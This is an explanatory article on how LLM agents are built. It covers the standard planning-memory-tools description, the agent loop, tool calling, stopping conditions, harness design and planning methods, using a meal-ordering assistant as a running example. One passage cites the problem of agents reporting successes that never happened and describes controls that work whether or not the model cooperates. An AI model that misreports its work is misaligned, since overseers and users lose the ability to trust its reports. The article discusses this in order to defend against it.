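# The standard architecture of LLM agents and the design decisions it leaves out

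## The standard description and where it came from

An LLM agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses the next steps towards a goal that a person has set. The system can search the web, edit files, run code or place an order, because other software carries out the actions that the model specifies. Suppliers of agent software mostly describe the model as a "reasoning engine" surrounded by modules for planning, memory and tools. This standard description of an agent appears in product documentation, tutorials and university courses, usually next to a diagram of a single agent.

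### Basic terms

An LLM is a neural network that takes text, and often images, and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Manning's *Core components*, a textbook chapter for agent builders, describes the model as a probabilistic machine that learns patterns from a large amount of training data and then predicts the next token. Because the model is probabilistic, the same input can produce different outputs.

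The prompt is the text given to the model. Developers usually open it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user seldom sees. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account in one call. Everything has to fit within that limit, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents.

A tool is a function outside the model that the model can use, such as a web search, a calculator or a shop's ordering service. The model only produces output, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, which gives the function's name and arguments in a fixed format. The code around the model, called the harness, interprets the call, runs the function and returns the result to the model.

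In an LLM agent, the model determines which step comes next, whereas in a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model performs some of them. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers because they use an LLM but don't let it control the execution.

### The description and its diagram

*Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) reports that most industry discussions introduce the LLM as the central reasoning engine and then add planning, memory and tools as three necessary modules. The paper cites five online guides in support, so the claim is an informed reading of the genre but falls short of a survey. It quotes a definition from one of those guides, NVIDIA's *Introduction to LLM Agents* (2023), in which an agent uses an LLM to reason through a problem, makes a plan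 to solve it, and executes the plan with a set of tools.

The usual diagram has a box in the middle for the model or the whole agent, connected by lines or arrows to surrounding boxes for planning, memory and tools. A user's request comes in from one side. NVIDIA's diagram follows this pattern, with an "agent core" in the middle. OpenAI's guide instead shows input, agent and output in a row, with a stack of layers below the agent for instructions, tools, guardrails (checks on what goes in and out) and hooks (points where a developer's own code can run). The guardrails and hooks have dashed outlines.

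Both show the parts of an agent without specifying how many times the model runs during a task or what happens when a tool fails.

### From sensors and actuators to planning, memory and tools

The word "agent" is much older than the LLM. Sypherd and Belle point to *Intelligent agents*, a 1995 survey by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, and note that academic researchers have had a well-defined concept of an agent for decades. In the classical description, an agent perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A decision procedure connects the two, but the description doesn't specify what that procedure consists of. In *What are AI Agents?*, Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, still lists several of the older kinds. A simple reflex agent follows fixed rules, such as resetting a password when certain keywords appear in a conversation. A utility-based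 agent compares the value of several outcomes and picks the best.

An LLM can serve as the decision procedure, and several current explanations explicitly give it that role. IBM's developer site describes an agent as a "wrapped" LLM with an environment, sensors, actuators and a decision-making mechanism. AWS's architectural guidance places its modules inside a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. In Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to LLM Agents*, the agent observes its environment through text and acts on it through tools, while planning selects the actions and memory keeps track of those already taken.

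Two open-source demonstrations from 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, brought the idea to a wide audience. NVIDIA credits projects like these with first showing that agents could work through complex problems with little human intervention. Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, reproduced AutoGPT's system prompt in her June 2023 blog post, *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*. The prompt gives a good idea of what an agent was at that point.

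The user supplied a name, a description and a list of goals. The prompt then instructed the model to make decisions without seeking the user's help, stated that its short-term memory was limited to roughly 4,000 words, and instructed it to save important information to files immediately. Next, the prompt listed twenty commands, including searching Google, reading and deleting files, running Python code and sending a tweet. The model had to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with fields for its reasoning, plan, self-criticism and next command.

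AutoGPT already had all three modules of the standard description, though none looked much like a module. Planning was a field in the model's reply, memory was partly an instruction to write things down, and the tools were a numbered list in the prompt. The same list included commands for starting and messaging other agents, and one for declaring the task complete and shutting down. AutoGPT needed these commands, but the usual diagram doesn't show them.

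Weng drew the pieces together. In her account the LLM functions as the agent's "brain", and three components complement it.

Planning means breaking a large task into subgoals and reflecting on past actions to improve later ones. Weng left open where this happens. A plan can come from a simple prompt asking for the steps, from task-specific instructions, or from a human. She also described LLM+P, in which the LLM translates the problem into a formal planning language, a conventional planning program solves it, and the LLM translates the solution back into ordinary language.

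She borrowed from psychology to describe memory. She offered a rough mapping in which human short-term memory corresponds to whatever the model can learn from the text in its context window, and long-term memory to an external database that the agent can search. This used the word "memory" for two very different mechanisms, and later diagrams generally kept the word.

Tool use, the third component, lets the model call outside services for information missing from its training or for abilities such as running code. Weng warned about this component too, citing a 2022 experiment by Karpas and colleagues in which a model with access to a calculator could not reliably extract the right numbers from arithmetic word problems. Although the calculator worked, knowing when and how to use it depended on the model.

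She closed with three limitations that she saw across the systems she had reviewed:

- The context window is finite, which restricts how much history, instruction and tool output the model can work with. Searching an external store helps, but in her judgement it is less powerful than having the material in full view.
- Planning over a long history remains hard, and LLMs struggle to adjust a plan when an unexpected error occurs.
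- The parts communicate in natural language, and the model's output is unreliable. It may contain formatting errors, or the model may refuse an instruction. Much of the code in the demonstrations, AutoGPT's included, therefore went into parsing what the model had written.

These observations were about the models of 2023, and the first difficulty has since eased. In late 2024, Sypherd and Belle listed context windows of 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o and more than two million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The difficulties on the list concern what passes between the components and how a task unfolds over time, which a diagram of components omits. Weng discussed these difficulties in the same post as her diagram.

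NVIDIA's post, later the same year, reworked her components into four parts: an agent core, a memory module, tools and a planning module. The agent core holds the agent's goals, a short manual for the tools, guidance on when to use which planning module, relevant items from memory and, optionally, a persona. The post describes short-term memory as a record of the thoughts and actions that go into answering one question, and long-term memory as a log of conversations over weeks or months. In its planning example, an analyst asks how much a company's data centre revenue grew between two quarters. The agent has to split this into three questions, one for each quarter's figure and one for the difference.

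The post acknowledges that no definition of an LLM agent is widely accepted. But it has no list of limitations like Weng's, so a reader who started there would have learned about the components but not the problems that arise between them.

### Current definitions compared

Among the large suppliers, AWS's description is closest to the 2023 pattern. It lists a foundation model as the reasoning engine, a planning module, a memory module and tool integration, and adds learning and reflection. IBM's *What are AI agents?* also covers planning, memory and tool calling. Google Cloud's *Core concepts of AI agents* has six headings, none of which is planning. OpenAI's guide and Microsoft's overview of its Foundry Agent Service list only three components: a model, instructions and tools.

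| Source | Parts named | Place of planning | Place of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng | LLM as "brain", planning, memory, tool use | Its own component | Its own component |
| NVIDIA | Agent core, memory module, tools, planning module | Its own module | Its own module |
| AWS | Foundation model, planning module, memory module, tool integration, learning and reflection | Its own module | Its own module |
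| IBM | Planning, memory, tool calling | First of three stages, with goal initialization | A store of past interactions |
| Google Cloud | Models, grounding, tools, data architecture, orchestration, runtime | Inside orchestration | Inside data architecture |
| OpenAI | Model, tools, instructions | No separate part | No separate part |
| Microsoft | Model, instructions, tools | No separate part | One of the built-in tools |

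Tools are the only component in every row besides the model, which IBM's list leaves implicit. The descriptions differ most on planning. Google has treated it as part of orchestration, the logic that decides which tools run and in what order, since at least September 2024, when it released a white paper by Julia Wiesinger, Patrick Marlow and Vladimir Vuskovic. The paper describes three layers, which PPC Land (2025) gives as model, orchestration and tools. According to The Decoder's *Google opens its AI agent playbook*, the orchestration layer manages planning and logic. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* assigns planning to the model, which also interprets instructions and decides what to do next.

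The lists also vary within a single company. OpenAI's *Building agents* lists instructions, guardrails and tools. Microsoft's training page *Azure AI Foundry Agent Service* lists knowledge where the newer overview lists instructions. IBM's *What is AI agent planning?* lists planning as one of eight modules, which also include perception, communication and learning. These differences suggest that the lists do not record the parts of a finished machine.

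More likely, a product's list follows what the customer has to fill in. OpenAI's first code sample creates an agent by giving it a name, some instructions and a tool. Microsoft's simplest agents consist entirely of configuration, namely instructions, a choice of model and tools. Neither has a field for planning, so planning is left off the list, although the agent may do a good deal of it. OpenAI's current developer documentation is organized even more around what the customer has to handle. It mentions in an opening sentence that agents plan, use tools and keep context across steps, then sorts OpenAI's products by whether the customer or OpenAI runs the agent and which of them manages its state between tasks.

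The phrase "reasoning engine" did not come from the two 2023 posts, in which Weng wrote of a "brain" and a "core controller", and NVIDIA of an agent core. It is hard to establish who first applied the phrase to agents. By December 2024 it was familiar enough for Sypherd and Belle to use it as shorthand for the industry view, and both AWS and Google Cloud use it now.

The phrase misleadingly suggests that reasoning and planning happen in separate components, when planning is itself a kind of reasoning. Prompting Guide, a widely read tutorial site, is inconsistent about the division. Its *LLM Agents* page describes the LLM as the brain and planning as a separate aid, whereas its *Agent Components* page describes planning as the brain.

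Memory causes similar confusion. A model on its own does not retain memory across sessions. It starts each call with its training and the input it receives, and any continuity comes from software that stores earlier material and supplies it again. AWS, however, writes that the LLM retains some memory across sessions by default.

### What the description is good for, and what it hides

The standard description works well as a first explanation. Someone who has only used a chatbot can learn from one sentence what has to change before the chatbot can do a job. IBM Research's *Large language models revolutionized AI. LLM agents are what’s next* uses this description, with engineers adding modules to LLMs to improve their memory, planning and tool calling. Teachers still rely on it. Qi (2026), in *Intro*, starts students with a "Brain (Reasoning Engine)" and its surrounding components, then adds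 collaboration between agents, safety and evaluation.

Sypherd and Belle accept this, but argue that the description suits only the most basic agents and omits choices that matter when building a robust one. They trace the problem to a gap between research and industry. Researchers have a demanding idea of an agent, as an autonomous system with beliefs, reasoning, planning and control, while industry has condensed the history of that idea into a sentence and a diagram. They propose keeping the diagram as a framework, since practitioners already know it, and organizing research findings around it.

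Sypherd and Belle keep the names planning, memory and tools. Their one structural change is to replace the diagram's reasoning engine with control flow, by which they mean the ability to determine what needs doing to answer a request. The agent takes in the user's message, selects an action, looks at the result and continues until it decides to stop.

The change from "engine" to "control flow" matters because control flow has to be designed, whereas an engine can be bought ready-made. Under the new heading they can ask how the system processes the model's output before the next step, how it handles errors, how it recognises the end of a task, which role the model plays at each point and how much earlier material it sees. They also want an agent to be able to skip components it doesn't need, so that it can answer a simple question directly without using the planning module.

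The critique reviews other people's research, reports no experiments, and covers only single agents whose model the builder cannot alter. It leaves out human oversight during evaluation and the maintenance of an agent after launch, and it has no heading for permissions or for hostile text that an agent might come across in its work. These limits do not affect the case for control flow, because a system that makes many model calls in a row needs something to govern the sequence.

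Their running example is an assistant for a pescetarian, someone who eats fish but no other meat. A simpler version shows the difficulty. A user tells a meal assistant that they have rice, beans and tomatoes, and asks it to suggest a recipe and order any missing ingredients. The user mentioned a nut allergy in an earlier conversation. The assistant has one tool for searching a recipe book and another for ordering from a grocery shop.

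The standard description covers this request. Planning divides it into finding a recipe and ordering the ingredients, memory supplies the allergy, and the tools do the searching and the buying. But the builder still has most of the decisions to make. The first is whether the assistant may spend the user's money without asking. The builder must also decide how the assistant recognizes in an earlier conversation that the allergy is worth storing, and how the model receives that information when choosing between recipes. The search may return two suitable dishes or two hundred. The shop may reject the order because the model named a product it does not stock, and the assistant then has to try again, change the recipe or go back to the user.

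## The model and the loop that runs it

When the meal assistant searches for a recipe, places an order and reports to the user, the model runs at least three times. Each time, the harness has to send it the record of what has happened so far.

### One call to the model

The model, or "reasoning engine", is closer to a function that takes text and returns text than to a machine that stays on for the length of a task. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through a single call in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness sends OpenAI's server instructions, the definitions of the available tools and a list of everything that has happened so far. The server arranges these into one prompt and passes it to the model as tokens, represented as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The call ends with a response that contains either a message for the user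 or a request for a tool call.

Everything the model needs to know about the task has to be in that prompt. Codex therefore inserts a description of the sandbox (the isolated environment that limits what its commands can reach), any standing instructions from the developer or the user, and a note of the current folder before the user's first message. The meal assistant's harness would also have to insert the nut allergy, because the model can't work it out by reasoning.

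Codex sends the whole history with every call. OpenAI's interface lets a request refer to an earlier response instead, but Bolin explains that Codex avoids this, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who do not let OpenAI store their data. If each step adds *k* tokens to the history, *n* calls send *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens a step, the fiftieth call sends 50,000 tokens, and all fifty together send 1,275,000.

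Model providers mitigate this with prompt caching, which reuses earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as a previous one. With caching, the computation needed to run the model grows roughly in proportion to the length of the history instead of its square. An early version of Codex lost this saving because it listed some external tools in an inconsistent order. When the working folder changes during a task, Codex now adds a new message instead of editing the old one, so the start of the prompt still matches.

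Chance also affects the choice of every token. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, for example 60%, 30% and 10% if there are three, and the software draws one. Sypherd and Belle describe three settings that control the draw.

- **Temperature** sharpens or flattens the probabilities. A temperature of *T* raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At 0.5, the three become about 78%, 20% and 2%.
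- **Top-p** removes unlikely tokens. At 0.8, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches 80%, so the third token drops out.
- **A seed** fixes the random draws, so the same input should give the same output as long as nothing else changes.

Sypherd and Belle suggest a temperature between 0 and 0.5 for more consistent results. In an agent, a small difference in one output affects later ones, because each output becomes part of the next input. If the meal assistant picks a different recipe on a second run, it then needs a different shopping list, and the two runs have little in common after that.

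### The agent loop

The code that turns separate calls into an agent can be very short:

```
history = [instructions, tool definitions, user's request]
steps = 0

repeat:
    if steps or cost has reached its limit:
        return "stopped by limit"

    context  = assemble(history)       # choose what to send
    response = call_model(context)     # one stateless call
    steps    = steps + 1
    message, tool_calls = parse(response)
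    add response to history

    if there are no tool_calls:
        return message                 # the usual ending

    for each call in tool_calls:
        result = run(call)             # the harness acts, or refuses
        add result to history
```

Some real agents are hardly longer. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding agents, including a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Code that circulated in March 2026. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is a research baseline of roughly 100 lines. It checks its limits, calls the model, runs the shell commands the model returns, adds their output to the history and starts again. Codex has about 1.1 million lines. The large systems use the same basic cycle, and most of their extra code deals with safety, the user interface and ways to add features.

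The last lines of the pseudocode allow several tool calls in one response, so an agent needs a rule for which calls can run at the same time. Claude Code runs tools together only if their developers have declared this safe, as they have for reading and searching files. Google's Gemini CLI runs file edits one at a time and gives every tool an extra argument that the model can use to ask for a call to wait for the one before it. The meal assistant could safely run two recipe searches at once, but it needs a recipe before it can place the order.

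The word "turn" has different meanings in Codex and in Anthropic's developer documentation. In Codex, a turn is everything between the user's message and the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. In Anthropic's documentation, each response from the model is a turn. A limit of twenty turns would therefore allow twenty full exchanges with the user under Codex's definition, but only twenty model responses under Anthropic's.

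### A request traced through the loop

Suppose the meal assistant's instructions allow it to spend up to £10 without asking. The harness has also retrieved a note that the user is allergic to nuts. The user writes: "I have rice, beans and tomatoes. Suggest a recipe and order anything I'm missing." The first call therefore sends four items: the instructions, the tool definitions, the note and the request. The model returns a tool call, shown here in a simplified version of the format that Codex uses:

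```
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_1",
 "name": "search_recipes",
 "arguments": {"have": ["rice", "beans", "tomatoes"],
               "exclude": ["nuts"]}}
```

The harness runs the search and adds the result, with the same identifier so that the model can match the two:

```
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_1",
 "output": "Tomato rice with beans. Missing: 1 onion, 1 lime."}
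```

The second call sends six items, the original four plus these two. This time the model calls `order_groceries` with one onion and one lime. The harness adds the shop's reply word for word: "Nothing ordered. Single limes not stocked. Nearest match: limes, pack of 4, £1.20."

The third call sends eight items. With the refusal in its context, the model orders the onion and the pack of four, and the shop confirms the order at £1.65. The fourth call sends ten items, and the model returns only text: "Tomato rice with beans uses everything you have. I've ordered an onion and a pack of four limes for £1.65." The response contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

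The assistant recovered from the refused order without a special routine for unavailable products, because the input to the next model call included the refusal. However, the loop doesn't ensure that the assistant accounts for the allergy. The model happened to exclude nuts from the search, but the harness would have run the search even if the model had included them.

### ReAct, native tool calls and forced formats

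This alternation between reasoning and acting is called ReAct, a name from a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues. The model writes a thought, chooses an action, receives an observation and repeats the cycle. Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls it the main way agents run today, and Barbaste and colleagues found some version of it in all eleven of their systems.

In the text-based form, the model writes its thought and its action in the same passage. For example, it might write that the user has rice, beans and tomatoes and that it should look for a recipe using all three, then add a line naming the search tool. The harness has to find and parse that line, and a misplaced bracket can stop the tool from running.

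Some agents still do a great deal of this work. In *Inside the Scaffold* ("scaffold" is a near-synonym for harness), Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. One of them, SWE-agent, includes ten parsers so that the same tools can work with models that write their calls differently. Another, AutoCodeRover, lets the model describe searches in ordinary language, then uses a second model call to turn the description into structured data. A task can involve up to 15 rounds of searching, so this can add up to 15 model calls.

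With native tool calling, the supplier's interface returns each tool call as a separate item with named fields, as in the recipe search above. Models trained to reason before answering can also return the thought as a separate item. In Codex, a response can contain a reasoning item next to the tool call, with a readable summary and an encrypted block. The harness sends both back on the next call so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. The cycle is still recognizably ReAct, but the developer no longer has to prompt for a thought and may see only a summary of it.

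An agent's action does not always match its stated thought. Rombaut cites a 2025 study of three coding agents by Bouzenia and Pradel, which found mismatches in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps. These mismatches were strongly associated with failure, but this is a correlation, and they may be a symptom of a run that was already going wrong.

Native calls need checking too. If a response reaches its maximum length partway through a tool call, repair software can sometimes turn the fragment into valid but incomplete data. An order for an onion and a lime could become an order for just an onion. Pi, a small open-source coding agent in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, therefore does not run any tool call from a response cut short by the length limit.

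Sypherd and Belle reported in late 2024 that structured output, which forces a model to write in a fixed format, can harm its reasoning, depending on how the supplier enforces the format. For example, this could happen if the format begins with a field for the answer, because the model has to commit to an answer before writing out its reasoning. They also pointed to evidence that agents can perform better when they act by writing code than when they fill in a prescribed structure.

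Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) similarly recommends giving the model room to think before it commits to an output, and using formats close to those that occur naturally in text on the internet. Writing code inside JSON, for example, requires the model to escape every quotation mark and line break, and it can make a mistake each time.

Later designs have moved in this direction. Five of Rombaut's 13 agents edit files by exact replacement: the model supplies the old text and the new text, so it never has to count lines. Aider, an older coding assistant, has 13 edit formats and picks one to suit the model. Codex can run tool calls as program code. Separate reasoning items may also help, since the model can work through the problem before any format applies. This is an inference from the design, because both Rombaut and Barbaste et al. compared how agents are built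 and did not measure whether the harm has gone away.

Training has tied models more closely to particular formats. According to Trivedy, who works on agents at the software company LangChain, suppliers now train models inside the harnesses they sell, which makes the models better at the actions those harnesses offer. But changing how a tool works can make the same model worse at using it. For example, a model may perform worse if a builder replaces a familiar file-editing tool with a neater one.

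### Deciding when to stop

In seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the loop normally ends when the model finishes a response without calling a tool. The model therefore determines when the loop stops, but a missing tool call is an ambiguous sign that the task is done. The final message may be an answer, but it may also be a question for the user, as Bolin notes. It could also be a promise to place an order, without the tool call needed to place it.

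In other designs, the model must signal explicitly that it has finished. Sypherd and Belle describe a stop phrase such as "TERMINATE", which should be easy to detect and unlikely to appear by accident. Mini-SWE-agent waits for a special exit message, and AutoGPT had a command for declaring the task complete. An explicit signal lets the model send a message without ending the run, but the model may omit the signal when the task is done, in which case the agent continues until something else stops it.

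Agents usually have a limit that stops the loop. Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default. Mini-SWE-agent has limits on steps, cost and elapsed time, and Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, can cap turns, spending and tokens separately. A cap on steps doesn't control cost well, because later steps usually carry a longer history and so cost more. Pi has no limit on steps or cost, which its developers document as a deliberate choice. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the loop runs until the model finishes unless the developer sets a limit.

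A limit can stop the agent partway through a task. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an agent takes four turns to fix a bug, and a cap of two would have ended the run before it edited the file. In the trace above, a cap of three calls would have been worse, because the assistant would have placed the order without telling the user. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, allows 90 iterations by default and then gives the model one last call to summarize its progress.

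When an agent stops, it needs to report why to the program that started it, because a half-finished job otherwise looks much like a finished one. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, reports different reasons for ending normally, being cancelled and reaching a limit on turns or tokens.

The opposite problem is stopping too early, which Trivedy lists among the weaknesses of current models on long tasks. Several harnesses now overrule the model's decision to finish. A "Ralph loop" intercepts the attempt to stop and gives the model the original prompt again in an empty context, while files on disk preserve its progress. If Hermes has changed code without testing it, the harness replaces the final answer with an instruction to continue. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, can have another model judge the finished run and send the agent back to work.

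All of these depend on a way to tell when the work is complete. Coding agents often have one, since a test suite passes or fails regardless of what the model writes about it. The meal assistant could check for an order number, but no test will establish that the user likes the recipe. If a harness keeps sending the agent back without a reliable test, the agent could repeat the same work several times at extra cost.

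At the other extreme, some requests need no tools. If the user asks whether brown rice takes longer to cook than white, the model can answer in its first response, and the loop ends after one call. Sypherd and Belle call this short-circuiting. As a counterexample, they cite OpenAI's o1 model, which in 2024 went through its full planning and thinking process even when told "Do nothing".

### Workflows and agents

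The loop lets the model decide what happens next, which many tasks do not need. Anthropic's guide distinguishes agents from workflows by this control. In a commentary on the guide, also titled *Building effective agents*, Willison praised it for defining "agent" at the start and then sticking to the definition, which he thought was rare.

The guide describes five kinds of workflow. In prompt chaining, each call works on the output of the previous one, and code can check the results between calls. Routing sorts requests and sends each type to its own prompt. Parallelization runs several calls at once, either on different parts of a task or on the same part to compare the answers. In the orchestrator-workers workflow, one model divides the task and passes the pieces to others. In the evaluator-optimizer workflow, one model produces a draft, another criticizes it, and the two steps repeat.

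Anthropic advises starting with the simplest arrangement that works, which for many applications is a single model call with some retrieved information and a few examples. Workflows suit well-defined tasks where predictability matters, while agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, provided the builder has some trust in the model's decisions. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound.

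A fixed sequence of steps can work well even on difficult tasks that look open-ended. The coding system Agentless runs ten stages in order, narrowing a problem down from files to functions to lines before it generates possible fixes. The Agentless paper reports results competitive with agent loops on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from GitHub. The comparison used earlier models, so it doesn't show that the same would hold today.

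The border between the two is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Anthropic counts orchestrator-workers as a workflow, although a model decides what the subtasks are. Rombaut examines who drives the loop in each coding agent, and in nine of the 13, the model selects the tools and controls the exploration. In Aider, the user picks the files and starts each round of edits. AutoCodeRover's code fixes the order of the stages, but the model chooses the searches within one of them. Prometheus also has a fixed map of stages, and the model acts freely within many of them.

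So a builder can make this decision separately for each step. Sypherd and Belle recommend using ordinary code for the parts of a task that must always happen. In the meal assistant, code could check every shopping list for nuts before it reaches the shop, while the model still chooses the recipe and deals with missing products.

### Five ways to build a loop

Even among systems that leave control to the model, the loop itself varies a good deal. Rombaut identifies five basic patterns, or "loop primitives":

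- **ReAct** takes one step at a time and uses each result to choose the next.
- **Generate-test-repair** produces a change, tests it and sends any errors back to the model. Aider does this up to three times by default.
- **Plan-execute** produces a plan before carrying out the work.
- **Multi-attempt retry** starts the whole task again. SWE-agent can make several complete attempts with different models and have a reviewing model select the best.
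- **Tree search** explores alternative actions from the same point and continues along the more promising branches.

Eleven of the 13 agents combine several of these. The exceptions are Agentless, which is a fixed pipeline, and mini-SWE-agent, which uses only ReAct. The agents often nest one inside another. SWE-agent, for example, runs a full ReAct loop within each of its attempts. In Moatless Tools, the code for a single step is entirely separate from the code that chooses the next step, so a developer can switch from a simple loop to a tree search by changing the configuration.

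The behavior that switch controls can be complex, as tree search shows. Moatless Tools scores each step from −100 to 100, passes the scores back to the steps that led there, and counts its visits to each branch, so that it can balance promising branches against untried ones. It keeps proposed file changes in memory, so returning to an earlier step takes little work. DARS-Agent instead resets its environment and repeats every action from the beginning to reach a branching point, so a branch 40 steps deep means rerunning 40 commands.

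The pattern works poorly for agents that act outside a computer's file system. The meal assistant could compare several recipes this way, but it cannot place three grocery orders, see which turns out best and undo the others.

Because of these differences, Rombaut objects to sorting agents by labels such as "planning", "tool-using" and "memory-augmented". A program that searches a tree of possible fixes and one that repeats a simple loop until the tests pass would both fit all of these labels, although they differ in cost and in how they can fail. Rombaut says the labels fit every agent in the study, even Aider, whose model has no tools to call.

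One person classified the study's 13 open-source coding agents, using AI assistance and checking its output against the code. The study is good evidence that the designs differ, but he did not test whether any pattern leads to better results.

### The model and its harness

Distinguishing these systems requires describing more than the model's abilities. Trivedy writes "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all the code, configuration and execution logic outside the model. By this definition even a chatbot has a simple harness, because something has to store the earlier messages and send them to the model again.

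The equation says where the harness begins but not what it must contain. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient:

1. A loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes while the task is running.
2. Tools that allow the model to change an external environment as well as read from it.
3. Active management of what enters and leaves the context.
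4. At least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a spending limit or an automatic test.

Ordinary code completion does not qualify, because it suggests the next few words without pursuing a task. Neither does a fixed pipeline, because the result of one step cannot change what comes next. The fourth condition addresses a failure that de Macedo considers central, in which an agent reports a success that never happened. He argues that instructing the model to be honest is a weak remedy and that checking the actual result is a stronger one.

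The third condition is the hardest to apply. De Macedo requires the selection to depend on the material's content, so cutting the oldest messages when space runs out does not count. Mini-SWE-agent sends its whole history to the model and crashes when the context window is full, so it seems to fail this condition, but Barbaste and colleagues treat it as a complete if minimal harness. The definition may fit harnesses suited to long tasks better than harnesses in general. De Macedo tests six well-known products against the definition and all six pass, but he acknowledges that he chose them because they were already harnesses.

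Barbaste and colleagues work from the code instead and find seven subsystems. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers agents beyond coding, divides the harness into six components. The table shows approximate matches between these lists and the standard description.

| Standard description | de Macedo | Barbaste and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
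|---|---|---|---|
| Model or "reasoning engine" | Outside the harness | LLM integration, which connects the model | Outside the harness |
| Planning | – | – | – |
| Memory | Context management | Memory and context | Context manager; state and artifact store |
| Tools | Tool interface | Tools and actions | Observation interface; action interface |
| No box | Agent loop | Agent loop | Control loop |
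| No box | Control mechanisms | Safety and permissions | Verification and governance |
| No box | – | Orchestration (work with other agents) | – |
| No box | – | Extensibility (ways to add features) | – |

Memory and tools appear in every column, so the standard description has good reason to include boxes for them. It has no box for the loop or for control, though all three accounts include a loop and some form of control. The accounts disagree about working with other agents. De Macedo considers it a design choice, while Barbaste and colleagues list it as a subsystem that a harness can deliberately leave empty.

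Planning is the only part of the standard description that has no component of its own in any of the three accounts, though the agents in these studies do plan. Codex, for example, has a planning tool called `update_plan`, which the model can call the same way it calls the shell.

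## Planning: a separate module or part of the model's work

Codex's `update_plan` tool takes a list of steps the model wrote, each marked as pending, in progress or completed, and shows it to the user. The tool does no planning itself. The planning box in the standard diagram could stand for this list, or for a program that systematically searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and can prove when none exists. A builder who wants to add planning therefore still has to choose what kind of planning to use.

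### Five mechanisms behind one label

Sypherd and Belle distinguish implicit from explicit planning. Planning is implicit when the model picks one step at a time, as in ReAct, or when it writes a plan and carries it out within a single response. It is explicit when the agent writes several steps and works through them over several calls to the model. Agents can also search over alternatives, or hand the problem to a conventional planning program.

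| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | The goal and everything that has happened so far | The next action | An early action rules out a later one that the model had not considered |
| Plan and execution in one call | The task description | A plan, followed by the finished answer | The model needs a fact that only turns up during the work |
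| Written plan with revisions | The goal, the current plan and the latest results | An updated plan and the next action | The model drifts from the plan, or keeps to it after the facts have changed |
| Search over alternatives | The goal and a way to score attempts | The attempt with the best score | The scores are unreliable, or the agent cannot undo an attempt |
| Classical planner | A formal description of the actions, starting state and goal | A sequence of actions that fits the description | The description is wrong, or the planner runs out of time |

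Sypherd and Belle think the first mechanism can work when the environment changes or the agent can observe only part of it, as on a web page. They advise against the single-call plan for complex tasks, because the model cannot receive any results until the call ends.

The best-known form of search is Tree of Thoughts. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) used a version that builds a plan in six rounds. In each round the model extends every surviving partial plan in three ways, scores the results from 0 to 10 and keeps the best two. The same model proposes and scores the extensions, so it can discard the right branch if it misjudges a situation.

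Classical planners need the problem in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. Another gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. Two actions for the meal assistant might be:

```
(:action order
  :parameters (?item)
  :precondition (in_stock ?item)
  :effect (have ?item))

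(:action make_burritos
  :precondition (and (have rice) (have beans) (have tortillas))
  :effect (dinner_ready))
```

The planner looks for a sequence of actions in which each action's conditions hold when it is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. In LLM+P, where the model only translates, the plan is guaranteed to be correct only for the description the planner receives. If the model leaves out the nut allergy, the planner can return a plan for a peanut stew that meets every condition in the description.

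*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach by sending error messages from the planner and a plan validator back to the model, which repairs the description over a few rounds. This catches faulty syntax and contradictions, but not omissions such as a forgotten allergy, which produce no error message. In *GenePlan* (2026), the model instead writes a program that solves a family of planning problems. These programs scored 0.91 on a measure of plan quality, compared with 0.93 for a classical planner given 30 minutes per problem.

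### One request planned in two ways

Suppose the recipe search returns burritos, for which the user lacks tortillas and an avocado, and the shop takes one item per order.

An assistant that plans one step at a time might order the avocado, receive a confirmation, and then try to order the tortillas, which the shop replies are out of stock. The next call to the model includes both replies, so the model searches again with avocado among the ingredients and finds a rice bowl. The user gets dinner, but partly through luck. If the first purchase had been useful only for burritos, the assistant would have wasted the user's money.

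An assistant with a written plan could start with this:

1. Find a nut-free recipe that uses rice, beans and tomatoes.
2. Order the ingredient that the dish most depends on.
3. Order the rest.
4. Tell the user what to cook.

Tortillas come first in the plan, so the shop refuses the order before the assistant has bought anything. The model then has to go back to step 1 and rewrite the plan, ruling out recipes with tortillas. A harness that ran the original steps in a fixed order would still buy the avocado and tell the user to make burritos.

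A classical planner would need a correction too. Its starting state listed tortillas as in stock, so the model would have to delete that fact and run the planner again.

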